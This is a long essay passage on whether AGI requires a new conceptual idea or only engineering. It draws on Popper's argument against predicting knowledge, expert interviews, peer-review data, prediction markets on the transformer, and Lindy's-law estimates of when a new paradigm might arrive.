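Researchers could more or less classify the transformer as engineering progress or a conceptual breakthrough because they had a paper to read and an older network to compare it with. Anyone who says what AGI still needs has no paper to read about the missing idea. One philosophical argument goes further and concludes that nobody can foresee a new idea at all, because foreseeing it in any detail would amount to having it.

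### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper aimed the argument at historicism, his name for the belief that history moves by fixed laws towards a definite end. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes it from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its core is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
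2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." naimisha_forest explains that if somebody in 1957 had understood what the internet would be and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper also claimed to have a proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

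Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known example in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first speaker describes a rim, a hub and an axle, and then realizes that this description was the invention, so nobody is going to invent the wheel later. MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new concepts, so he could accept that people predict many lesser inventions.

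To use this against a forecaster who sorts future advances, one has to spell out a little more:

1. To predict a new idea, a person has to say what the idea is.
2. Whoever can say what an idea is already has it.
3. An idea that somebody already has is not a future idea.
4. So nobody can predict a new idea.
5. To classify an advance, a person has to be able to predict the ideas in it.
6. So nobody can classify an advance in advance if it rests on a new idea.

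Popper and MacIntyre argued for the first four lines. Answering the question about AI requires the fifth, which is the weakest.

The third line is true by definition, which limits what can be concluded from it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such question. In the same way, the argument does not show that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, so Amodei could accept every line of it and still hold that the necessary ideas already exist.

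The second line equates having an idea with having the thing. According to Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, people did not have wheels until about 3500 BC, by which time they were casting alloys and building canals. Rolling a cylinder on its edge was easy, but joining a stable platform to it was difficult. The anthropologist David Anthony says that even after the "stroke of brilliance", the wheel and axle, making one was hard. So MacIntyre's speaker would have had the concept but not a working wheel and axle. Someone who has described a wheel can still sensibly predict when people will manage to build one, much as Uszkoreit's colleagues could have guessed how long their translation model would take once he had proposed it.

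One can also reject the first line. People at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without any idea of how to build a set. Mises Wire mentions this reply but sets it aside for the definitional objection. For forecasting, the television reply is the more useful of the two. "Someone will find a way to send moving pictures" is a prediction about an advance, and it leaves out how to do it, which MacIntyre's speaker included.

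The fifth line fails for a related reason. A doctor who has tested every known antibiotic on an infection in a dish, and seen them all fail, can say that the patient needs a new drug without being able to describe it. She knows the drug must be new because she has ruled out the existing ones. Nothing in Popper or MacIntyre rules this out. It is harder to do in AI because the ideas already on record in machine learning can be combined in more ways than anybody will ever try, whereas antibiotics come in a list and can be tested one at a time. The transformer, for example, was built mostly from parts that were on record by 2016.

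Popper proved only that a predictor cannot predict its own future results. He extended this to whole societies, reasoning that a society cannot know its own future knowledge, but one member may know something before the rest do. If Sutskever's undisclosed idea is a good one, he can classify it today, before the rest of the field can.

### Conditional predictions

Popper accepted some kinds of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Science mostly makes conditional predictions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because they can add to their laws the statement that the right conditions hold, and the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive enough for that statement to stay true. Popper doubted that modern society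 was like this.

A scaling law makes a conditional prediction that if a developer trains the same kind of model with ten times the compute, the loss will fall by about a certain amount. A date for AGI is an unconditional prophecy. To derive a date from a scaling law, a forecaster has to assume that the compute will arrive, that the curve will hold beyond the measured range, and that a model with so low a loss would be AGI. Popper would have been especially suspicious of the assumption that the curve will hold. He argued that a law holds everywhere, while a trend may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a trend has to be explained before anyone can rely on it.

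Still, Popper was attacking people who claimed scientific certainty about where history was going, and most people who give AI timelines claim only a probability. Someone can look at how long researchers took to close comparable gaps and estimate a 30% chance that they will close a certain gap within ten years. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such estimates, but it does rule out improving them by examining the idea that would close the gap.

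### Showing in advance that a design will fail

A doctor can see an antibiotic fail, but when a technology still works, evidence of its limits has to come from theory. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant called such a predicted limit a *presumptive anomaly*, unlike an ordinary anomaly in Kuhn's sense, which is something that has already gone wrong. The established design works well, but science gives engineers reason to think that it will fail, or that a very different design will do much better, under conditions nobody has yet met.

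Around 1930 aircraft flew with piston engines and propellers, and both were still getting better. Aerodynamic theory suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than anything in service, at speeds approaching that of sound, and that a propeller would not take it there. The tip of a blade moves forward with the aircraft and round with the propeller at the same time, so its speed through the air is

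$$v_{\text{tip}}=\sqrt{v_{\text{forward}}^2+v_{\text{rotation}}^2}$$

If an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and its propeller tips rotate at 250, the tips move through the air at about 320 metres per second. Ten kilometres up, sound travels at about 300, so the tips are supersonic while the aircraft is at only two-thirds of the speed of sound. Shock waves form on the blades, and the propeller wastes a growing share of the engine's power. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany were working on jet engines in the 1930s, when propeller aircraft still met the demands people made of them.

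In this case, people did judge in advance that more of the same would not be enough. The theory supported calling the advance a breakthrough in the fifth of the five senses (inputs not enough), and it showed engineers that they would have to drop the assumption that an aeroplane has a propeller. It did not settle whether anyone needed a new idea, because gas turbines and jet propulsion were both old ideas that engineers now had a new reason to pursue. It also did not determine what would replace the propeller, since a rocket has no propeller either.

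Dubach makes the same kind of claim about the transformer in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. He writes that recent proofs have shown the design's worst properties to be structural, not engineering problems that more data or compute could fix. His main example is that the computation attention requires grows with the square of the input's length. Duman Keles and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable unless a basic conjecture in the theory of computation is false. Dubach adds that a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 320 gigabytes of memory to hold what it has computed about a context of a million tokens.

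The proof is useful, but a structural limit can still be an engineering problem. Attention has no equivalent of the speed of sound. It keeps working as the text gets longer but needs more computation and memory, so whether it "fails" depends on how long a text somebody needs and how much they will pay. Memory use grows more slowly than computation, only in proportion to the length (320 gigabytes over a million tokens is 320 kilobytes for each). The proof also applies only to attention, and published designs already avoid full attention, so a company that ran into the limit might only need to adopt one of them. A forecaster who wants to argue from a presumptive anomaly to "AGI needs a new idea" has to show both that the present design will fall short and that no existing alternative will be enough. The turbojet's history is an example of the first, and the doctor's short list of antibiotics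 helped with the second.

### Twenty-five experts on the limits of deep learning

Even where no theory rules a design out, experts can say what it cannot yet do. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and she published the results in 2021. Fifteen worked in machine learning or elsewhere in computer science, and the rest were philosophers, mathematicians, cognitive psychologists, neuroscientists and an engineer. She asked all of them what stood between deep learning and "high-level machine intelligence", by which she meant a system that does as well as an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. One prompt was "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?"

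Together they named 40 limitations. Cremer then looked for issues that the more hopeful and the more doubtful experts both brought up in support of opposite conclusions, and found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- whether they generalise well enough to justify optimism
- whether they can build compact causal models of the world
- whether planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough
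- whether a system has to learn by intervening in a real environment, and whether deep learning can

People who disagreed about the outlook often agreed on what was missing, but not on whether supplying it would take a new insight. The optimists found it plausible that researchers had already made all the basic discoveries and that incremental improvements could be enough. One was certain that existing techniques would work with as much compute as evolution had used. The pessimists expected that essential insights were missing and that researchers might have to change their paradigm. Cremer reports that pessimists took certain limitations, including those with grammar, as signs of a missing insight, while optimists thought that deep learning would overcome them or that intelligence did not require it to.

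Grammar is a good test because the interviews took place before GPT-3. One of the 40 entries was that networks were not good enough at composing and parsing sentences by grammatical rules. Chatbots since 2022 have done this well. They relied on larger transformers trained on more text, with no new theory of syntax, so the pessimists were wrong to think a conceptual breakthrough was needed. Models have also made rapid gains on abstraction benchmarks that people once thought would require new ideas. But luck played a part in the details the optimists got right. One expected incremental progress from convolutional attention applied to graphs and from training on code in public repositories. Training on code turned out to matter a great deal, but convolutions and graphs did not become the main approach. This is what one would expect if Popper's argument holds for the details of an advance but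 not for its outline.

I would not score the whole list this way, because some of the pessimists' entries have lasted. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise badly is recognisably the second of Cremer's five issues, six years later. Cremer chose her experts for variety, did not try to measure how common each view was, and did all the interviewing and coding herself. She also warns that the experts may have meant different things by words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation". If so, some who used the same label may have been describing different gaps.

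### Continual learning

Researchers now disagree about whether continual learning needs a conceptual breakthrough. Hassabis thinks it may take a new idea, Sutskever thinks a principle of learning is still missing, and some sceptics call it a basic research problem on which language models have made no progress. Amodei instead relies on trained models' ability to adapt to their context. If he is right, much of the task may be to give models longer contexts, which is engineering because developers know the goal and the method and can measure the result.

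If a model took in 50,000 tokens on each of 250 working days and kept them all in its context, it would hold 12.5 million tokens after a year. At the 320 kilobytes per token that follow from Dubach's figure, these would take up 4 terabytes of memory, and full attention over them would require about 156 times as much computation as over a million tokens. A company could afford this for one valued user but hardly for a hundred million, at least with the transformer as it stands. The longer-context plan is therefore engineering up to a certain number of users and a certain length of memory, and beyond that it runs into something like a presumptive anomaly.

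The disagreement also persists because "continual learning" covers more than one gap. Transformer describes researchers as wanting systems that can learn from experience, and from not much of it. Waymo's self-driving model meets only the first condition. It learns from experience, but it has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. The article's author passed her driving test after 50 hours of supervised practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Waymo's real miles alone come to more than 130,000 times as many hours. If the gap is that models stop learning on release, continuing to train them on new data is a known method that partly closes it. If the gap is that they need too much data, nobody has a method that works at scale. Amodei and Hassabis could both be right if they have different gaps in mind.

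Recent work on the alternatives does not decide between them. LeCun's preferred design, as Transformer describes it, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and makes its predictions there, whereas a language model predicts each word. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply the lessons to new situations. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, one version of this design, moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. This is evidence that the system can generalise from experience, but not that it can keep learning for months on the job. Planning of this sort is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

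### How well reviewers see what will matter

Conference reviewers have an easier job than forecasters because they judge advances that have already been made. If reviewers cannot tell which papers will matter, probably nobody can tell this about papers that have not been written.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), tested how consistent its reviewing was. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed about roughly 36%, so these did better than chance, but not by much. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that when the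 conference repeated the experiment in 2021, a second committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, counted the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no detectable connection with later citations (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, weak but real. They concluded that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Some rejected papers later received hundreds or thousands of citations. The most cited of them, which they do not name, has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

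The most relevant result concerns a second score, for which reviewers said whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a potentially major impact, or was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". This is nearly the question under debate here, asked of experts about finished work. The two committees agreed less on this score (a correlation of 0.27) than on quality (0.55), and its correlation with later citations was 0.16. Reviewers' confidence predicted citations better (0.25) than either score did, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to build on.

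These numbers probably understate reviewers' ability. The accepted papers had already been selected by review, and correlations shrink when the sample includes only the top of a range. Citations also measure a paper's effect, not its originality. The impact question mixed the two, so a reviewer who thought a paper useful but unoriginal had no clear way to say so. Even so, the mixed reviews of the transformer and RLHF papers are consistent with these numbers.

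### A bet on the transformer

Forecasters can avoid judging ideas by agreeing in advance on an outcome and a date. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush did this, although they expected opposite outcomes. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gives their proposition as whether, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" will still have "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing."

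With less than three months to go, the transformer seems likely to keep its position. In June, TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) described it as still the reference design for serious AI because it has "the best scaling story". Forecasts differ more than one would expect. On Manifold, where people bet play money on predictions, one copy of the market page shows 126 traders and a 56% chance that the proposition holds, and a later copy shows 129 traders and 64%. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), which has almost the same wording, stood at 98% with 19 forecasters. The small number of participants and the use of play money may account for much of the difference, but some traders were also plainly unsure what they were betting on.

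They asked, for instance, whether hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention layers with another kind called Mamba layers, would count. One trader betting on yes assumed that a hybrid would qualify as long as the added components "wouldn't be considered breakthrough technologies", a condition that depends on the same distinction the wager was supposed to replace. In a similar Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, people asked whether Mamba itself is a transformer. The market's creator reserved the right to use personal judgement and said that a result too close to call would count as a win for transformers.

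Other markets include a definition of a transformer. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a network as a transformer if attention does most of the mixing of information between tokens, and it accepts variants that need less compute, such as linear attention. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists core components, including multi-head self-attention, and allows certain modifications. A hybrid with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers would not meet the first definition unless Mamba counts as a form of linear attention. There is a mathematical case for counting it, since models of its family can be rewritten that way. The hybrid might meet the second definition because it contains attention layers. Both definitions are reasonable, but the same model could be a transformer under one and not the other.

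Frankle and Rush can settle their wager easily if the leading models on 1 January are ordinary transformers, as seems likely. It would be hard to settle only if something had partly replaced the transformer, which is also when people would most want to know the answer. A win for the transformer would reveal little about whether the field had needed a new idea, because a new way of training, however original, would leave the transformer in place. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against the transformer after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead.

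## Whether a difference of degree is enough for the argument

A network with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers is partly a transformer, and many other advances are just as hard to classify as either engineering progress or conceptual breakthrough. A forecaster who expects a long wait for AGI can accept this and make the weaker claim that research tasks lie on a scale from grunt work to insight, and that AGI depends on work near the insight end. This claim can still support a long timeline, but only with premises about the scale that people often leave unstated.

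### The argument about automated research

The scale matters most in the debate about AI systems that do AI research. One common case for a very short timeline starts from benchmarks, which here are sets of test tasks in machine-learning engineering:

1. AI systems will soon get nearly full marks on these benchmarks.
2. A list of gaps separates that from doing a research engineer's job, such as longer tasks, larger bodies of code and slower feedback.
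3. At recent rates of progress, AI systems will cross the gaps within a few years.
4. A company with automated engineers will then improve its methods several times faster, perhaps five times.
5. So AGI will follow soon afterwards.

Pessimists object to the step from faster engineering to AGI. The benchmark tasks come with a goal and a scoring method, and none of them requires thinking of a new way to build AI. If AGI does require a new way, automation would speed up the less important part of the research. There may also be a chicken-and-egg problem, because making AI systems good at insight might itself take insight.

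Optimists reply that the distinction between old and new paradigms will probably hold up no better than the older one between truly understanding language and merely imitating it. They ask whether the distinction is binary or a matter of degree. If it is a matter of degree, they ask how anyone would measure progress, and why pessimists are sure that language models haven't been making it for years. They also point out that experts keep naming things that language models supposedly can't do without a new paradigm, such as the grammar on Cremer's list, and that the models then do them a year or two later. That record is a good reason to distrust the next such claim, but it does not show that present methods will reach AGI, let alone within three years.

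A pessimist can grant that insight is a dimension and restate the argument:

1. Research tasks lie on a scale from grunt work to insight.
2. The closer a task lies to the insight end, the less AI systems speed it up.
3. Much of the work that remains before AGI lies near that end.
4. So automation will bring AGI forward by much less than it speeds up engineering.

This version of the argument doesn't need a clear boundary. For example, machines have made clocks far cheaper to produce but have barely lowered the cost of haircuts, and people can see that difference without a theory of where one kind of production ends and the other begins. The argument now depends on its second and third steps, which are both factual claims.

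### An idea that did not wait for computers

Pessimists sometimes cite belief propagation, a method for calculating probabilities when many uncertain facts are related, in support of the second step. It is usually credited to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who published it in 1982. The method did not need a modern computer, and since the nineteenth century social scientists had been collecting data that might have suited it. So more compute and faster programmers probably would not have produced it any sooner.

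The arithmetic is indeed light, as an example from error-correcting codes shows. Suppose a sender transmits three bits over a noisy line, and both ends have agreed that the three will contain an even number of 1s. From the signal alone, the receiver estimates that the bits are 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. On that evidence the first bit looks like a 0. But if the total is even, the first bit is a 1 exactly when one of the other two is a 1 and the other is a 0, and the probability of that is

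$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$$

The receiver combines this message from the rule with the evidence for the first bit itself:

$$\frac{0.4\times0.82}{0.4\times0.82+0.6\times0.18}\approx0.75$$

So the first bit is probably a 1 after all. In a practical code, thousands of bits each take part in several such rules, called parity checks. The receiver keeps passing messages between bits and checks until the probabilities settle. The answer is exact if the network of bits and checks contains no loops. If it does contain loops, the same evidence can be counted twice, so the answer is only approximate.

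The example is a code because Robert Gallager had used the method on codes twenty years before Pearl. Neal (2006), in *Software for Low Density Parity Check Codes*, writes that Gallager invented these codes in the early 1960s and that David MacKay and Neal himself reinvented them in the mid-1990s. The decoding method Gallager published in 1962 is belief propagation applied to one kind of problem.

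Gallager and Pearl each had part of a more powerful later idea, which was to use their method on almost any network and accept approximate answers. Gallager was willing to approximate, but he was decoding messages and did not present his method as a general way of reasoning about probabilities. Pearl wanted a general method, but he also wanted exact answers, so at first he kept to networks without loops. Frey and MacKay described the later idea in terms of Pearl's algorithm. They wrote that the exact calculation is intractable for powerful codes, but that a decoder can approximate it by running the algorithm on the code's network.

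This history weakens the example. A machine that had read all the engineering literature of 1965 might have pointed a statistician to Gallager's paper, and that search is close to the grunt-work end of the scale. But the machine would also have had to notice that a parity check plays the same part in the calculation as, say, a disease that links several symptoms. Noticing this is a good deal of the insight, though it may be easier than inventing the method from scratch.

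Another part of the story was plainly empirical. In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, MacKay and Neal (1996) reported that Gallager's codes did substantially better in practice than the standard codes of the time. They came almost as close to the theoretical limit on reliable communication over a noisy channel as turbo codes, the best of the newer codes. Researchers had left a very good idea largely unused for three decades, and a set of measurements changed their minds. Those measurements were much easier to make in 1996 than in 1962, and automated engineers would have helped with them.

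It is also unclear how typical belief propagation is. *Foom and Doom 1* argues that a much more powerful kind of AI may remain undiscovered, and considers the objection that somebody would have found it already. It concedes that sudden breakthroughs which "could have happened" many years earlier are rather rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. The exceptions it lists include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part nearer the hands. Neither product had attracted nearly as much money and talent as AI does now. Still, the pessimist may need only one such breakthrough, since a single missing idea could hold up AGI.

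### AlphaGo in 2016

Both sides cite AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. A pessimist can call its combination of methods foundational. An optimist can answer that other game-playing programs had already used the methods, that combining them was tasteful engineering, and that people called it a breakthrough only after seeing how well it worked.

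That last claim can be checked against reactions from the time. In a January blog post about AlphaGo, before the famous match, Irpan (2016) judged that there had been "a clear roadmap of what needed to happen, and people figured it out." DeepMind trained two networks on records of expert games. The small one played quick games to the end to help evaluate positions. The large one, which proposed moves, resembled a network from a December 2014 paper, and DeepMind improved it further through self-play. Irpan still thought the result exceptionally impressive.

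In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, Langford pointed out that people had known for a decade that Monte Carlo tree search, which values a move by playing out many random continuations, works unusually well in Go. He therefore wondered whether AlphaGo's algorithm would carry over to games where the technique works less well. DeepMind gave a partial answer in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without random continuations or training on expert games. Michael Nielsen, a computer scientist writing in Quanta Magazine, compared AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the chess computer whose technology had proved useful for little else. He expected AlphaGo's technology to be more widely useful, though not because Go is harder than chess or because the win came a decade earlier than expected.

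Within weeks, without the benefit of hindsight, Irpan and Langford had identified which parts of AlphaGo were already known, and Nielsen had predicted that it would have a lasting effect. All three could be right, since they were judging different things. Optimists today often argue that because AlphaGo used only known parts, known parts will be enough for AGI, which is a different problem from Go. Langford accepted much of the premise, since he thought AlphaGo relied heavily on a known technique, but he rejected the claim, then circulating online, that AI needed no further big breakthroughs.

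### The heap

Showing that a difference is only a matter of degree does not end the discussion, though some optimists treat it as if it does. An old Greek puzzle, usually credited to Eubulides, shows why. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Anyone who accepts both claims must agree that after 9,999 removals, the single grain left is still a heap.

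Philosophers still disagree about where the paradox of the heap goes wrong. Some think a heap stops being one at an exact but unknowable number of grains. Others think a pile can be a heap to some degree, or that "this is a heap" is neither true nor false of a medium-sized pile. Very few conclude that there are no heaps, or that a truckload of sand is no different from a grain. Kuhn's remark about tidal waves and erosion relied on the same idea, that intermediate cases do not make the extremes alike.

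A vague distinction is therefore good enough for anyone who deals only with the extremes. Fixing a bug in a training program and inventing a theory of learning differ enough for a forecaster to treat them differently. But several advances people cite in this debate lie in the middle. AlphaGo followed a roadmap but took skill to assemble. Belief propagation includes some work near each end and some in between. If the advances that AGI still needs are like these, the pessimist has to estimate, in numbers, how close they are to the insight end.

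### Putting numbers on the scale

A small calculation shows which numbers matter. Suppose ten years of work remain at today's pace, and researchers sort it into five grades, with pure grunt work at grade 1 and pure insight at grade 5. If $w_g$ is the number of years of work in grade $g$, and automation makes that work go $s_g$ times faster, the new total is

$$T=\sum_{g=1}^{5}\frac{w_g}{s_g}$$

Suppose automation speeds up grade 1 fivefold, grade 2 fourfold, and so on to grade 5, where it makes no difference. Two years of work in every grade would then take $2/5+2/4+2/3+2/2+2/1$, or about 4.6 years. The table compares this steep decline with a gentle one, in which the speed-up falls only from 5 to 3. It also varies how the work is divided among the grades. "Mostly grunt work" means 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 years in grades 1 to 5, and "mostly insight" means the reverse. The figures are invented for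 illustration.

| Where the ten years of work lie | Speed-ups of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Speed-ups of 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly grunt work | 2.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Evenly spread | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Mostly insight | 6.4 years | 2.9 years |

Moving the work from one end to the other more than doubles the wait if the speed-up falls steeply, but makes little difference if it falls gently. The pessimist therefore has to show both that AGI needs a lot of insight and that automation speeds up insight much less than engineering. Even in the row and column that suit the pessimist best, AGI arrives more than three years sooner than it would without automation. Automation would leave the date unchanged only if all ten years of work were in grade 5.

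When forecasters disagree about how to classify a task, their totals also differ less with the scale than with a single line. If one forecaster puts a year's work in grade 4 and another puts it in grade 5, their totals in the steep column differ by half a year. With a single line between a fivefold speed-up and none, they would differ by 0.8 of a year.

Optimists can fairly argue that the decline is gentle. New ideas in AI often come out of experiments, so a laboratory that can run experiments with very little human labour should find more of them. Published research also contains many half-tested ideas that someone could retry on modern hardware. A low success rate would not matter much if each attempt used few resources.

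Writing the code for an experiment may soon cost almost nothing, but running it takes compute, and a laboratory already short of compute gains little from having more experiments ready to run. This limits how much automation can speed up both engineering and insight. It would delay AGI, but the delay would come from a shortage of chips and would not show that anyone lacks an idea.

### What the scale measures

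The five criteria for a conceptual breakthrough would rank advances in different orders, and insight has no unit that could settle the ranking, as the number of grains does for heaps. The transformer ranks above residual connections if the test is broken assumptions, and below them if the test is whether more of the old inputs would have been enough. Saying that a task is near the insight end means little until someone chooses which order to use.

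Ranking tasks by how much they resist being sped up, the natural choice for an argument about automation, makes the argument circular. The second step, that AI speeds up tasks less the closer they lie to the insight end, becomes true by definition. The third step becomes the claim that much of the remaining work will resist automation, which is what the pessimist set out to show.

The alternative is to rank tasks by something else, such as how far they depart from published work. The second step is then a claim that could turn out false. To test it, judges could rate many past research tasks for novelty without knowing how AI systems had done on them, and researchers could then measure how much time the systems save on each one. The belief-propagation story suggests that novelty and time saved would match only roughly, because an idea can be very new to the statisticians who need it but already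 published in an engineering journal, where a machine could find it.

### Building a system that has ideas

In the chicken-and-egg objection, "insight" means two different things, so the objection needs separate treatment. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue, one participant argues that when people ask whether AGI is near, "it's the ability to originarily gain ideas that we're asking about", and that language models and image generators lack this ability. The other says his median time to superintelligence is decades after talking with some people and under ten years after talking with others.

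Even if AGI must be able to originate ideas, its developers may not need a new idea to give it that ability. Evolution produced people who have ideas through a process that involved none. A developer might likewise get such a system by scaling a known method, and that work would be engineering even though its product can originate ideas. The pessimist must therefore also claim that known methods will not produce the ability however far anyone scales them.

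The claim does not follow in the other direction either. If today's models cannot originate ideas, people must for now supply any ideas the research needs, and they will be the bottleneck once everything else is automated. How much this matters depends on how many ideas the research needs.

### Smooth performance and new designs

A smooth rise in the best benchmark scores over many years can look like evidence that it does not matter whether further progress requires new insights. A forecaster might extend the curve and assume that researchers will find whatever ideas they need.

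However, performance can improve continuously even when the underlying designs do not. A chart of the fastest way to travel would join up the horse and the car, but engineers developed the car from a different line of machines, not by breeding better horses. On this view, AGI could come from a line of research that few people now favour, and the performance curve would still look smooth afterwards.

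Optimists can accept the change of lineage and still point out that performance seldom jumps. The cars of 1910 were not much better than horses for a long journey, and early refrigerators competed with natural ice cut from lakes. Rockets are probably the clearest exception. When transformers replaced LSTMs, the record for predicting text showed at most a change of slope. This pattern counts especially against the combined view that AGI is still far off and that the missing idea, when it comes, will transform the world within a year, because such a rapid change would need a jump in performance that new designs seldom bring.

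The curve is smooth because a new design usually starts out worse than the old one, its supporters improve it, and everybody else switches when it becomes slightly better. A chart of the best performance at each date leaves out the years when the new design was still worse. It therefore cannot show whether the old design would have kept improving on its own, or whether a successor is now being developed. Anyone who extends the curve assumes that a successor will be ready when the present design slows down. Earlier successors in AI have arrived more or less in time, which is some evidence for that assumption, but there have been only a few.

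Many small changes can also add up to a large improvement without any new lineage. In one public contest, volunteers cut the time to train a small language model about fifteenfold through some twenty improvements, which touched almost every part of the model and its training program. Nobody would call most of these breakthroughs. If getting from today's models to AGI takes only steps like these, the pessimist's third premise fails, because little of the work lies near the insight end. A smooth progress curve is equally consistent with many small steps and with a change of lineage.

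### Tasks that are easy to check

Recent evidence bears more on the grunt-work end of the scale. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of a certain class of software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take a person years or even decades. These tasks are reasonably difficult, but they are easy and cheap to check and require little ideation. For AI systems to succeed nine times out of ten, the forecast is that the tasks must be short enough for a person to finish in hours or days. These are one forecaster's expectations, not measurements, and the author warns that the length for high reliability depends heavily on which tasks one picks.

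The forecast has two conditions, that a task is easy to check and that it needs few new ideas. A task can meet one condition without the other. Belief propagation was hard to think of but would have been easy to check, since anyone could have worked a small example both ways and compared the answers. A new method for training large models may take an afternoon to think of but be very expensive to check at full scale. Learning to run a company is even harder to check, since the results of a decision may take years to appear, and it may still be unclear how much was luck.

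The difficulty of checking answers is a more definite reason than the need for insight to expect the speed-up to fall along the scale. Reasoning models improve most where answers are easy to score, and once there is a good test for a skill, developers can also train models to do well on it. The skills left over are disproportionately those that nobody knows how to measure, and progress on benchmarks will tend to overstate progress on them. A pessimist can use this to defend the second premise without a theory of insight. But better ways of checking research may then remove the obstacle, and finding them might well be an engineering problem.

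Redwood Research also reports that the new evidence led the author to raise the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%, though the author calls these guesses unstable. So a forecaster who expects AI systems to manage some software projects that would take people years still thinks it more than 70% likely that AI research will not be fully automated two years later. Some of that doubt may be about whether AI systems can produce new ideas, but poor reliability and work that is hard to check would also be enough to keep human researchers necessary.

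## How the choice of label changes a forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know what the missing idea is can still use how often ideas of that size have appeared to estimate when the next one will. This doesn't require a theory of insight, but the forecaster has to decide which past advances count.

### Nine years or sixteen

Scott Alexander makes such an estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on his blog. He is answering people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about. For the sake of argument he grants them the new paradigm and asks how different it has to be from what exists. These are his landmarks on the road to today's models:

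- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with further layers between its input and its output
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
- 2022: RLHF and chatbots
- 2024: chain of thought, as in reasoning models

Alexander reads the list as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun usually think the field went wrong with the transformer. So AGI may need an advance as big as the transformer or, on a more demanding view, one as big as deep learning.

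To estimate when either will come, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the median time something will continue to last equals the time it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an advance of its size is nine more years. For an advance the size of deep learning, the median wait is sixteen years. He also gives a 25% chance that a transformer-sized advance will come within about three years, and one the size of deep learning within about five.

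All four numbers come from one formula. If $a$ years have passed without a successor, the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years is

$$P(\text{wait}>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The chance that no successor has appeared after $t$ years is one half when $t=a$, which gives the medians. It is three quarters when $t=a/3$, so there is a 25% chance of a successor within 3 years for $a=9$ and within 5.3 years for $a=16$. There is also a 25% chance that the wait will last more than $3a$, which is 27 years for the transformer and 48 for deep learning. Alexander wants to show that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI in the next few years, and the calculation supports this if one trusts the rule. But he leaves out the long waits, and a pessimist could use the same calculation to cite a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years.

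### Why the wait gets longer as time passes

In an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander defends Lindy's law as the default for anyone who knows nothing about how a process works. A visitor who reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would be foolish to expect an eruption within the hour, but if the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another one soon is quite likely.

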